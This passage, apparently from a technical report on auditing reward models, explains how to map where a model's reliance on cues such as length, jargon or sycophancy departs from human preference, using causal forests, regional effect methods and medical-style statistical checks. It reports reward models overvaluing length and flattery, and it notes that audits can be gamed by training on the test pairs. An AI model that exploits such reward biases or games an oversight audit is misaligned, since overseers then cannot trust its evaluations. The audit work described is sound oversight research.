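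Athey and Wager applied the package to simulated data based on an experiment in US schools, with 10,391 students in 76 schools. Students at the same school may resemble each other in unmeasured ways, so Athey and Wager sampled whole schools instead of individual students to grow each tree. Model audits often need the same precaution. For example, the legal task in Wang and colleagues' fairness benchmark contains many rephrasings of each scenario, so a forest that treated every question as independent would produce intervals that are much too narrow.

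The school data also show that a forest can produce varied estimates without good evidence that the effects vary. The estimates differed visibly between students, but Athey and Wager found no significant difference in average effect between students with high and low estimates. They also tested whether the estimates predicted the actual differences in effect, and that result was not significant either. Both tests are indirect because nobody could observe the same student's outcome both with and without the treatment. An auditor with counterfactual pairs can compare the forest's estimates directly with the measured differences on new inputs.

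### Letting the effect of a prompt vary by query

In *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a related forest to predict which instructions help a language model on which tasks. The prompt was the treatment and the query was the input. They ran 201 prompts on each of 185 mathematics problems, which gave 37,185 scores, and collected similar data for chart-drawing and data-analysis tasks.

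Chen and colleagues converted each prompt and query into a list of numbers, using a model that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and compressed the lists to a few dimensions. They then predicted the score and the prompt's numbers from the query alone and subtracted these predictions from the actual values. They used the forest to estimate how the remaining differences in prompts affected the remaining differences in scores for each kind of query, and used these estimates to search for a good prompt for each query. On all three tasks, the resulting prompts had higher overall accuracy than those from the other methods tested. When the researchers replaced the causal estimates with ordinary predictions of the score, performance fell, especially on hard queries.

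They attribute this to removing confounding between prompts and queries. But they tried every prompt on every query, so hard queries got the same prompts as easy ones. The benefit more likely came from subtracting each query's difficulty, which reduces noise.

The study suggests that a forest can learn how the effect of a wording change depends on the input, but it would need two changes to serve as a map. First, an auditor would have to define its regions by properties such as the kind of request, because the compressed lists of numbers that now define them mean nothing to an overseer. Second, it would need more inputs. There are 37,185 scores, but everything the forest can learn about differences between mathematics problems comes from 185 problems. An auditor with a fixed budget would usually do better to test more inputs than more versions of each.

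### Explaining what drives the forest

An average of hundreds of trees has no single set of regions to print. Packages such as grf rank the properties by how often and how early the trees split on them, but this ranking can favour properties with many distinct values over yes-or-no ones. *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist, 2026) instead divides the estimated effect into a constant, a part for each property and a part for each pair of properties. The part for a pair contains only what the two properties cannot explain separately. It can then report each part's share of the variation in the effect.

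One of their examples is close to an audit of a cue. In a US survey, researchers asked people whether the country spends too much on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", choosing the wording at random. With the first wording, 48% said "too much", compared with 11% with the second. Political views accounted for 52% of the estimated variation in this effect, party identification for 23% and years of education for 7%. But the wording affected conservatives only about 5 points more than liberals, which is small compared with the average effect of 37 points. A property can therefore account for most of the variation in an effect even when the effect varies little.

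The method provides no measure of uncertainty, and Patinier and colleagues warn that small datasets may lead to spurious findings. It also reproduces the forest's errors. In a simulation with correlated properties, where differences in the effect made up about 1% of the variance in outcomes, the forest captured only about 40% of the true variation in the effect, yet the decomposition described the forest's estimates almost perfectly.

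Ihlo and Behr instead change how the trees grow. If the cue is random, the effect in a region should on average equal the weighted average of the effects in its two parts. In the example above, 0.8 × 23.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 19, which is the overall effect. Confounding can break this equality, and their algorithm labels a split as a correction for bias when the discrepancy is larger than the difference in effects between the two parts. In an experiment with random assignment, many such splits would suggest a problem, such as the auditor having discarded failed rewrites more often for one version than for the other.

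### What attribution scores measure instead

Many tools claim to show how much a model uses each feature without any editing of inputs. Two of the most common are SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both assign every feature of an input a score, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output over a set of reference inputs:

Σⱼ Φⱼ(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

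Φⱼ is the score for feature j and f is the model. This property is called completeness. The reference set is typically the training data for SHAP and a single blank input for Integrated Gradients.

Completeness makes the scores easy to misread, because they compare an answer with the reference set, while reliance is how the reward changes when the cue changes in that answer. For example, a reward model might respond only to length, with a reward that rises steadily up to 200 words and then stays at 6. If the average reward over the reference answers is 4, completeness requires the length score of a 300-word answer to be 6 − 4 = +2. Cutting 20 words from that answer would not change its reward, though an overseer might conclude from the score that it would lower it. An answer with a reward of exactly 4 has a score of zero, although adding 20 words would raise its reward.

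Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. They consider methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule based only on these scores can guarantee better than random guessing about, for instance, whether the model responds to small changes in a feature near a given input. Two models can have the same scores even if they behave very differently near that input, and different scores even if they behave the same way there.

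The theorem concerns the worst case in a class of models, so it does not imply that the scores mislead for every trained model. They are reliable for linear models, for example. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found average-case failures, in theory for random polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend that users state exactly what they want to know and then run the model repeatedly on changed inputs, as an auditor does with counterfactual pairs.

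*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a later paper, gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry overlapping information, as length and coverage do in the help service, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can depend on different features. If one version of a reward model relies mostly on length and another mostly on coverage, a ranking that is faithful to each must change between them. This is a smaller problem for an auditor who only wants to describe one particular model. But the auditor's measurements may no longer hold after the developer retrains the model, even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

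## Comparing the two and drawing the regions

The analyst finds the gap between warrant and reliance by subtracting one from the other. The result can mislead if the two numbers come from different scales, inputs or edits.

### What the two measurements must share

To compare the model's scores with the judges' choices, the analyst records which version of each answer the model scores higher. Averaging the judges' individual votes, rather than taking the majority in each pair, avoids exaggerating their preference. Suppose that in every pair each judge independently has a 70% chance of preferring the longer answer. A majority of three judges will then prefer it in 78% of pairs (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). A model that prefers the longer answer 70% of the time would seem to undervalue length by 8 percentage points, only because of how the analyst counted the votes.

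Both numbers must also describe the same mix of inputs, even within a region. Suppose half of the help service's requests for explanation concern simple topics and half concern hard ones. People and the model both prefer the longer answer 50% of the time on simple topics and 90% of the time on hard ones. If three quarters of the judges' sample is hard topics, their average is 80%, while the model's average on the even mix is 70%. The analyst would report a gap of −10 points even though people and the model agree on both kinds of topic.

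Finally, the judges and the model must compare the same two rewrites. The study that comes closest to measuring a gap this way shows what can go wrong when they don't.

### Gaps for five cues

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five cues: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. They made counterfactual pairs with the double rewriting of Reber and colleagues and gave them to four reward models and three language models acting as judges. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue. The results rest on two formulas:

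Skew = (1/N) Σ 1(Δsᵢ > 0)

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1(Δsᵢ > 0) − 1(Hᵢ)|

Δsᵢ is the score of the version with more of the cue minus the score of the other version. Hᵢ is the statement that most judges preferred the version with more of the cue, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Skew is therefore how often the model scores the version with more of the cue higher, and the same calculation for the judges gives the human skew. The gap is the difference between the two skews. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree.

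On average, the reward models conflicted with the majority in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was about 15% for list structure and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the reward models in 60.1%, a gap of 26 points. People preferred the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs and the reward models in 47.5%, a gap of 27 points.

The jargon result is worse than the gap suggests, because the reward models conflicted with the majority at least as often as a model that picked without regard to people's preferences would. If such a model picked the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, it would conflict with the majority in 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 48.5% of them.

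Sycophancy shows why the sign matters. The reward models preferred the agreeable version about as often as people did, so the gap was close to zero, but they disagreed with the human majority in about 41% of pairs. Perhaps they overvalue agreement on some topics and undervalue it on others, which a map could reveal. But the human votes may be too noisy to tell. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 74.1% agreement among the judges, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, while three judges tossing coins would be expected to score 75%. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 85.7%, but those judges were the researchers themselves, who consider a preference for vague answers to scientific questions a clear flaw.

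The study also found that annotators of the reward models' training data chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it, compared with 20.9% in the controlled pairs. Taking the warrant from the training data would have given a gap of −7 points instead of +27. The prompts and annotators also differed between the two datasets, so confounding may not explain the whole discrepancy.

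Each gap covers a cue's whole pool of prompts, not a region within it. The prompts were ordinary user questions for length, structure and jargon; opinionated questions for sycophancy; and mostly questions about language-processing research for vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues classified prompts as technical or non-technical when they labelled training data, but they don't report a separate gap for each type. Splitting the jargon pairs this way would give a natural first map, but with about 50 pairs of each type, each gap would be uncertain by about 18 points either way.

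### How regional effect methods divide the inputs

Statisticians already have methods for dividing inputs according to how a model responds to a feature. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, proceed as follows:

1. For each input, vary the feature of interest over a range of values, keep everything else fixed and record the predictions. This gives one curve per input.
2. Subtract each curve's own average, so that only its shape remains.
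3. Try every split on every other feature, and choose the one that leaves the curves on each side closest to their average curve.
4. Repeat within each side.

The REPID paper applies its method to a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. In the average curve, predicted survival fell with age up to about 20 and then levelled off. REPID split the passengers mainly by sex, class and fare, which removed 64% of the variation between the curves. For men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival fell steeply from infancy to adulthood. For women in those groups who had paid a high fare, or who travelled in a better class, it stayed high at every age.

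If the cue is either present or absent, each curve has only two points, which differ by dᵢ. After step 2 the points are −dᵢ/2 and +dᵢ/2, and the squared distance from the average curve is (dᵢ − d̄)²/2, where d̄ is the average difference. REPID then becomes an ordinary regression tree on d, which chooses the same splits as the causal-tree criterion in the previous section.

REPID handles one feature at a time. A later method, GADGET, from Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, finds regions that suit several features at once. For feature j and region A, it measures the remaining variation as

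R_j(A) = Σₖ Σᵢ [h_j(xₖ, i) − h̄_j(xₖ, A)]²

Here h_j(xₖ, i) is the effect of feature j on input i at the value xₖ, and h̄_j(xₖ, A) is the average effect at that value in the region. The sums run over the values of the feature and the inputs in the region. The user chooses a set S of features to explain and a set Z of features to split on. At each step, GADGET tries the splits on Z and takes the one that minimises

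Σ_{j∈S} [R_j(A_left) + R_j(A_right)]

Splitting stops at a maximum depth, at a minimum number of cases per region, or when the next split would achieve less than a fraction γ of the previous split's improvement. In the experiments, γ ranged from 0.1 to 0.25. A higher γ gives fewer regions, which are easier to read but hide more variation.

In one test, Herbinger and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 cases where the outcome was x₃ + 3x₁ when x₃ was above zero and x₃ − 3x₁ otherwise, plus noise. The average curve for x₁ was almost flat, as if x₁ did not matter. GADGET split the data at x₃ = −0.003, almost exactly the true boundary, which removed 98.6% of the variation in the effect of x₁.

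The method was less reliable when x₁ and x₃ were strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, GADGET's first split of the neural network's inputs used the wrong feature in 30% of runs, because the curves included predictions for combinations that were absent from the network's training data. A version that uses only small changes around each real input always split on the right feature. An auditor of the help service could have the same problem after expanding a one-word answer to 500 words.

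Herbinger and colleagues also applied GADGET to a model that predicts a defendant's risk of committing another violent crime, using data on 3,373 people. The algorithm split them by age and then by number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the variation. Differences by ethnicity and gender seemed largest among people over 32 with more prior crimes and people under 32 with fewer. Under a normative standard that gives ethnicity no weight, the warrant for relying on ethnicity is zero everywhere, so any reliance on it is a gap. But the algorithm chose regions to suit five features at once, and most of the variation came from age and prior crimes, so regions chosen for ethnicity alone might look different.

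### Dependence between features

The most recent of these methods addresses a further source of confusion. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, observe that methods for explaining a model often contradict each other, either because features interact or because they are correlated. In their example, the model computes

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

and X₄ tends to be high when X₃ is high. Raising X₄ by one unit, with the rest fixed, raises the output by 2. Comparing cases that happen to have high and low X₄ gives a larger difference, because X₃ differs too. The two calculations agree once X₃ is held constant, so splitting on X₃ resolves the contradiction. Splitting on X₂ does the same for X₁, whose effect is +3 when X₂ is 1 and −3 when it is −1.

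GRANITE looks for regions that minimise the disagreement between two explanations the analyst chooses. REPID and GADGET are special cases in which the disagreement comes from interactions. On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, one level of splits reduced this disagreement to 30% of its original size for one type of model, and three levels reduced it to 4%. For disagreement caused by correlated features, the figures were 36% and 11%.

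The correlated features in the help service are length and coverage. An auditor who can't afford rewrites could try GRANITE to find regions where comparing long and short answers in the logs gives about the same result as changing the length. The method works best when effects change abruptly. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that an effect that changes gradually may need so many regions that the map becomes hard to read.

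### Varying reliance and unjustified reliance

Like a causal tree, all three methods divide the inputs by the model's behaviour alone. This can be far from what an overseer needs, as two imaginary reward models for the help service show. Model A values length exactly as people do, while Model B prefers the longer answer 69% of the time, whatever the request.

| Kind of request | Warrant | Reliance of A | Gap of A | Reliance of B | Gap of B |
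|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for explanation | 20 | 20 | 0 | 19 | −1 |
| Short factual questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | +19 |
| Troubleshooting requests | 45 | 45 | 0 | 19 | −26 |

A regional effect method would divide model A's inputs into three regions, though nothing is wrong in any of them. It would not divide model B's inputs, even though something is wrong in half of the traffic.

An analyst could map reliance and warrant separately and then subtract the warrant map from the reliance map, but each map has its own errors. In the previous section, a tree that stopped early merged explanations and factual questions into one region with a reliance of 23.75 points. Subtracting the correct warrants of 20 and 0 from that figure gives gaps of 3.75 and 23.75, but the true gaps are 0 and 30.

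### Splitting on the gap

The alternative is to subtract within each pair and then look for regions. Let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the version with the cue, 0 if it prefers the other version and ½ for a tie. Let hᵢ be the share of judges who prefer the version with the cue, counting a tie as half a vote. The difference for the pair, in points, is

gᵢ = 100 × (mᵢ − hᵢ)

For inputs with properties x, its average is

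E[g | X = x] = (100 E[m | x] − 50) − (100 E[h | x] − 50) = reliance(x) − warrant(x)

which is gap(x). Any method for finding regions with different averages can now use g in place of the model's response. This is a proposal that combines published parts, namely rewritten pairs, human votes and regression trees. It is not an established method.

With 1,000 pairs from the help service in the usual proportions, the causal-tree criterion gives these values when applied to g:

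| First split | Gap for this kind | Gap for the rest | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting requests | −45 | 11.25 | 506 |
| Short factual questions | +30 | −12.9 | 386 |
| Requests for explanation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tree first splits off troubleshooting. Separating factual questions from explanations then scores 500 × 300 / (1,000 × 800) × 30² = 169, compared with 19 when the tree used reliance alone. With a minimum improvement of 20, the tree merged these two kinds before but now separates them.

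The last row shows a weakness of choosing one split at a time. Outside the requests for explanation, the excess on factual questions cancels out the shortfall on troubleshooting. If "is this a request for explanation?" were the only property recorded, the tree would detect neither. An analyst should therefore record many properties of each request and allow a few splits that bring no immediate improvement.

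To classify each region, the analyst needs to fix in advance a margin within which a gap is too small to matter. With a margin of 10 points, a region shows justified use if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies between −10 and +10. It shows unjustified use if the whole interval lies above +10, and a neglected good reason if the whole interval lies below −10. Otherwise there is not enough evidence to classify the region. The table adds a new kind of request for which the service has only 12 pairs.

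| Region | Pairs | Gap and 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for explanation | 500 | 0 (−6 to +6) | Justified use |
| Short factual questions | 300 | +30 (+23 to +37) | Unjustified use |
| Troubleshooting requests | 200 | −45 (−53 to −37) | Neglected good reason |
| Refund requests | 12 | +17 (−20 to +54) | Not enough evidence |

These intervals assume that each pair has one judge and that, within a region, the model's choices are unrelated to the judge's. If the two agree more often than unrelated choices would, comparing them on the same pairs makes the estimate more precise. For explanations, unrelated choices would match in 58% of pairs. If 80% matched, the interval would shrink from ±6 points to ±4. When a tree has chosen the regions, the analyst must estimate the gaps from pairs that the tree did not use.

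The verdicts need adjusting when a cue counts against an answer. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, a warrant of −29 points, while the reward models' reliance was only −2.5. The gap is positive, so the rule above would give "unjustified use", but the models barely respond to jargon when they should mark it down. The verdict does fit length, which the models favoured (+10) and people disliked (−16). Because a positive gap can mean either problem, a map should print the reliance and the warrant next to it.

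The main cost of splitting on the gap is human judgement. An auditor can run a model on thousands of pairs cheaply, but every pair also needs human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid one dollar per submission and collected 300 judgements for most cues. At that rate, ten regions with 100 pairs each and three judges per pair would cost about $3,000 per cue.

### Regions of high error

A different line of research looks for regions where a model makes many mistakes, whatever the cause. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define an error slice as a group of inputs whose average loss exceeds the overall average by some threshold:

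E[loss | slice] > E[loss] + ε

The group should also be coherent enough for a person to recognise what its members have in common.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) finds such slices in image classifiers that first predict concepts people understand, such as "blonde hair", and then predict the label from those concepts. It collects the images that the classifier got wrong and identifies the concepts that, if altered, would most change its predictions. It then groups these images by the classifier's scores for those concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

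One of their tests shows what this approach can miss. Each image contains two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the label is their sum. Konforti and colleagues coloured 90% of the images with two ones red, making red a cue for the answer 2. CB-SLICE found the errors on the uncoloured pairs of ones. But if a classifier answers 2 for the red pairs because they are red, its answers are right, so these images never enter the analysis. If every pair of ones in the test data were red, there might be no errors to find. An auditor with counterfactual pairs would remove the colour and check whether the answer changes. Any change would be a gap, because colour has no bearing on the sum.

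Conversely, a gap map can miss errors that the cue doesn't cause. CB-SLICE also found a group of images in which the classifier read a 3 on the right as a 2, and so answered 5 instead of 6. If changing the colour of these images leaves the answer at 5, the reliance on colour and its warrant are both zero, so the map shows no problem even though every answer is wrong.

Language models make such errors too. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find codes in documents made up of linked tables. It failed on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. In several cases it stopped partway and returned an intermediate entry. An auditor who mapped the model's reliance on a surface cue, such as the wording of the question, could find no gap and miss this failure.

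Error slices can also suggest which cues to test. Konforti and colleagues examined a classifier on bird photographs in which land birds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water. The background is an obvious cue to test, but the classifier still got about 80% of land birds on water right. In one slice of land birds that it mistook for waterbirds, the errors came largely from wrongly predicting that the bird was medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, so size is worth mapping as well as the background.

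## Checking the map and reporting it

Anyone who searches enough groups of inputs for error slices or gaps will find some that look bad by chance. Faulty edits, disputed votes and regions where opposite errors mask each other can also make a map inaccurate, and even an accurate map goes out of date when the model or its users change. Many of the tests for these problems come from medicine, where researchers have long argued about when to believe that a drug works differently for different patients.

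### How many pairs a region needs

Assume, as before, that each pair has one judge, whose choices within a region are unrelated to the model's. The standard error of the gap is then

SE = √{[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n}

where p is how often the model prefers the longer version, q is how often the judges do, and n is the number of pairs. For short factual questions, p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, so the part in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured gap of 30 points.

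| Pairs | 95% interval | Range for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±28 points | +2 to +58 |
| 80 | ±14 points | +16 to +44 |
| 200 | ±9 points | +21 to +39 |

With 20 pairs, the analyst can barely tell that there is a gap, let alone that it exceeds the 10-point margin. With 40 pairs, the interval is about ±20 points, and its lower end may or may not exceed the margin, depending on chance. With about 80 pairs, the analyst has an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict.

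Showing that a region is sound takes far more pairs. On requests for explanation, where the model and the judges both prefer the longer version 70% of the time, the whole interval has to fit between −10 and +10. It takes about 440 pairs to have an 80% chance of that. An analyst on a small budget should therefore expect a map with a few clear faults and many regions marked "not enough evidence".

These figures assume unrelated prompts, not rephrasings of the same few questions.

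### Searching many regions

Some well-known subgroup effects in medicine were probably due to chance. ISIS-2, an aspirin trial, found that the drug slightly harmed patients born under Gemini or Libra and substantially helped everyone else. The investigators ran that comparison as a provocation, but doctors have acted on similar findings. The manual *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first large trial of aspirin after minor strokes found a benefit in men but not in women. Many physicians withheld aspirin from women for years, and later studies failed to reproduce the difference.

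An analyst who tests 20 sound regions at the 5% level has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of flagging at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each region is then tested at the 0.25% level, and its interval extends 3.02 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. For short factual questions, 200 pairs give a range of +16 to +44, which is still entirely above the margin. Twenty pairs give −13 to +73, which no longer excludes zero. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of the right verdict rises from about 80 to about 150.

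Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which may be stricter than an overseer wants. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged regions. Suppose the five smallest p-values from the 20 tests are 0.0004, 0.0021, 0.006, 0.03 and 0.04. All five regions pass without correction, and two pass under Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20 and so on, then accepts every region up to the last one whose p-value is within its threshold. Here that is the third, with a threshold of 0.0075, so three regions pass. Benjamini–Hochberg is a reasonable way to pick regions for a second look, with Bonferroni for the final verdicts.

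The count of regions has to include every region the analyst examined, not just those in the final table. If a tree searched hundreds of possible splits, there is no simple count, and the analyst needs fresh data.

A related mistake is to compare whether each gap's interval excludes zero instead of comparing the gaps themselves. Suppose the gap is +15 points on both billing questions, from 200 pairs, and delivery questions, from 20 pairs. Only the billing interval excludes zero, but this is no evidence that the model treats the two kinds of question differently. To claim a difference, the analyst needs an interval for the difference between the gaps. Researchers often skip this step. *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects* (Gabler, Duan and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 319 trials from five leading medical journals. In 29% the investigators formally tested whether the effect varied,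 and in another 28% they reported results for subgroups without any such test.

### Confirming a region on fresh data

The best protection is to test a region on pairs that were not used to find it, as in honest splitting. The PATH Statement (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020), consensus guidance on predicting which patients benefit from a treatment, describes the same safeguard for medical trials.

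Few researchers do this. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH Statement. Some analyses sorted patients by a single score, their predicted risk of a bad outcome, and compared the treatment's effect across levels of risk. Others searched many characteristics, typically 17, for ones that changed the effect. Only 10 of the 41 searches included a check on outside data. Selby and colleagues rated 87% of the claims from the single-score analyses as credible, compared with 32% of the claims from the searches. Their criteria favor analyses that test few characteristics with cut-offs set in advance, so the single-score analyses were bound to rate well. The ratings don't show how many of the claims were true.

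The single-score design would suit a map, though. An auditor can fit a forest to the gaps in half of the pairs, then use it to predict the gaps in the other half and compare the measured gaps of the pairs with the highest predictions to those of the pairs with the lowest. This is only one test, however many properties the forest uses.

A test for any variation at all should come before the naming of regions. *WATCH* (2024), a workflow for companies that run clinical trials, has this order: an overall test, then a search for the characteristics associated with the effect, then graphs of how the effect varies. For a map with regions fixed in advance, the overall test can use the standard statistic

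Q = Σ (gapₖ − ḡ)² / SEₖ²

where gapₖ and SEₖ are the gap and standard error in region k, and ḡ is the average gap with each region weighted by 1/SEₖ². With 500 explanations, 300 factual questions and 200 troubleshooting requests, Q is about 199. If the gap were the same in all three regions, Q would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. A test of the average gap alone, which is zero, would have found nothing. Q has the opposite blind spot. If a model overvalued length by 20 points everywhere, Q would be small, and the auditor would have to look at the average.

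When there are no fixed regions, *WATCH* users can run the overall test on an estimated effect for each patient, as *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) proposes. An auditor can run the same test on the measured gap for each pair.

Before collecting the fresh pairs, the analyst should write down the regions, the expected direction of each gap, the margin and the number of pairs, ideally in a document whose date others can check. *Comparing methods to assess treatment effect heterogeneity in general parametric regression models* (2025) adds that researchers should record outside evidence for the likely characteristics before they start the analysis. Otherwise they can find a plausible explanation for any result.

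ICEMAN turns such advice into five questions about a claimed subgroup effect in a trial. The right-hand column adapts them to a map.

| ICEMAN question | Most credible answer | For a map |
|---|---|---|
| Did the investigators predict the direction? | Yes, in an earlier protocol | The analyst predicted over-use or under-use of the cue |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Strongly, from a related trial | An earlier audit of a similar model found the same gap |
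| Is chance an unlikely explanation? | p ≤ 0.005 for the difference | The region's gap differs from the gap elsewhere |
| Did they test few characteristics? | Three or fewer, or a correction for the number | The analyst counted and corrected for every region |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Yes, by using the full range of values | Nobody chose the word count for a "short" question to maximise the gap |

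One answer in the worst category usually limits a claim to moderate credibility, and two limit it to low. A region found by trial and error therefore usually can't be rated highly credible, even if its p-value is small. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* that the thresholds are arbitrary. They also doubt that anyone will ever have enough data to check the ratings, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings. AI auditors are better placed to run such checks because they can generate new pairs whenever they like.

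In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited language models' confidence scores, which estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. They used one set of prompts to find groups of answers with misleading scores, a second to test those groups and a third for the final evaluation. Every group that led to a correction consisted of answers of a particular length. In one group of 510 long answers from a Qwen model, the average confidence was 92%, but only about 1% of the answers were correct. The rule that flagged these answers selected groups with error rates of at least 97% in all three sets.

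Dey and colleagues then read some of the answers. All 20 long ones in their sample had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and stopped before completing a final answer. The region was real, but "cut-off answers" would have described it better than "long answers". If a developer doubled the limit, a rule that flagged answers by length would start flagging complete answers. An analyst should read examples from a confirmed region before describing it in words.

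### Edits that change more than the cue

Fresh pairs do not help if the same rewriter introduces the same flaw into all of them. A gap is suspect if it changes when the analyst switches rewriters or if it comes mostly from a few odd pairs. Matched neutral edits show whether the model is reacting to rewording in general. The person who reads a random sample of the rewrites from each region should not know the model's scores.

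If the reader finds no fault in 60 pairs, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the region's pairs are faulty. This limits how far faulty pairs can shift the average, since each contributes between −100 and +100 points. If the true gap on clean pairs is 30 points and 5% of the pairs are faulty, the measured gap lies between 0.95 × 30 − 5 = 23.5 and 0.95 × 30 + 5 = 33.5, apart from sampling error. The verdict would be the same anywhere in that range, but it might change if the gap were 12 points.

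### Votes that are wrong or contested

The warrant can be wrong even when the judges are careful. They may misunderstand the standard, lack the knowledge to apply it, or differ from the people whose preferences matter. To test for this, a second panel, recruited separately, votes on a subset of the pairs without seeing the first panel's votes. If the panels' averages differ by more than sampling error, the analyst has to find out why before blaming the model.

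It also helps to report how wrong the warrant would have to be to change the verdict. With 200 pairs, the gap on short factual questions is 30 ± 9 points, and the verdict requires the lower end to stay above 10. The warrant could therefore rise from 0 to about 11 points before the verdict became "not enough evidence". At 11 points, judges would prefer the longer answer 61% of the time instead of 50%, so a reader who thinks people slightly prefer longer answers can still accept this verdict.

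Some disagreement comes from the standard itself, since a written rubric can miss things that people value. Spangher and colleagues found that stated criteria tend to miss more of people's shared preferences when more people take part in the judgement. A rubric may therefore substitute less well for the votes of thousands of customers than for one editor's decision.

### Opposite errors inside one region

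If the gap on requests for explanation is zero because an excess on simple topics cancels an equal shortfall on hard ones, collecting more pairs will only make the estimate of zero more precise.

Dey and colleagues simulated this problem with confidence scores, using prompts from two equally common subgroups. At every score level, answers were correct more often than the score indicated in one subgroup and less often in the other, by the same amount. With errors of 10 points and 500 prompts, an audit that only compared the scores with the overall accuracy at each level raised an alarm in 4.6% of runs, which was no better than chance given the test's 5% false-alarm rate. An audit that also recorded each prompt's subgroup raised an alarm in 97.4% of runs.

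Errors of 5 points were harder to detect:

| Prompts | Score only | Score and subgroup | Subgroup only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 12.7% | 19.4% |
| 500 | 5.4% | 44.5% | 65.4% |
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 97.9% | 99.8% |

The score-only test raised an alarm in about 5% of runs, however many prompts it included. The test aimed only at the subgroup did best, which is a reason to name a suspected property in advance. But a narrow test can miss other errors. When the simulated scores were wrong in the same way for both subgroups, the subgroup test raised an alarm in only 5.4% of runs with 500 prompts, compared with 67.7% for the score-only test.

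To detect errors that cancel, an auditor must observe the property that separates them, or something closely related to it. The researchers knew this property in the simulation because they had created it. A real auditor has to guess which property it is, and can only test guesses for which there is suitable data. If the help service's logs do not record how hard a topic is, someone has to label a sample for difficulty before the auditor can test that guess.

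Outside auditors may not get access to the data that exist. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They found that common ways of protecting privacy, such as removing or coarsening individual records, could make estimates of differences between demographic groups unreliable. Estimating these differences is simpler than building a map, which involves more properties and smaller groups.

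An analyst can find a sign that a region should be split without knowing the hidden property that divides it. Suppose a region contains equal numbers of simple and hard topics. The judges prefer the longer answer 50% of the time on simple topics and 90% on hard ones, while the model prefers it 70% of the time on both. The average gap is zero, but two judges will disagree with each other in 34% of pairs, and the model will disagree with a judge in 42%. When a region shows this pattern, the analyst should try splitting it, though the extra disagreement could also come from random errors by the model.

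### A new model or new traffic

A map describes one version of a model. After an update, the auditor has to measure reliance again, but can reuse the human votes as long as the pairs and the standard stay the same. Collecting those votes is the most expensive step, so the auditor can afford to rerun the whole set for every version. Some pairs should stay secret, because a developer who trains on them could close the gap on those pairs without closing it on others.

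Changes in traffic are harder to notice. If short factual questions grow from 30% to 40% of requests and explanations shrink from 50% to 40%, the model's average gap moves from 0 to 0.4 × 30 − 0.2 × 45 = +3 points, even though the model hasn't changed. The regional gaps still hold, so the analyst only needs to update the shares. A change inside a region is worse, for example if customers start asking about harder topics. A shift in the recorded properties of the requests is a sign of such a change, and the analyst can test for it with a new sample of pairs from current traffic.

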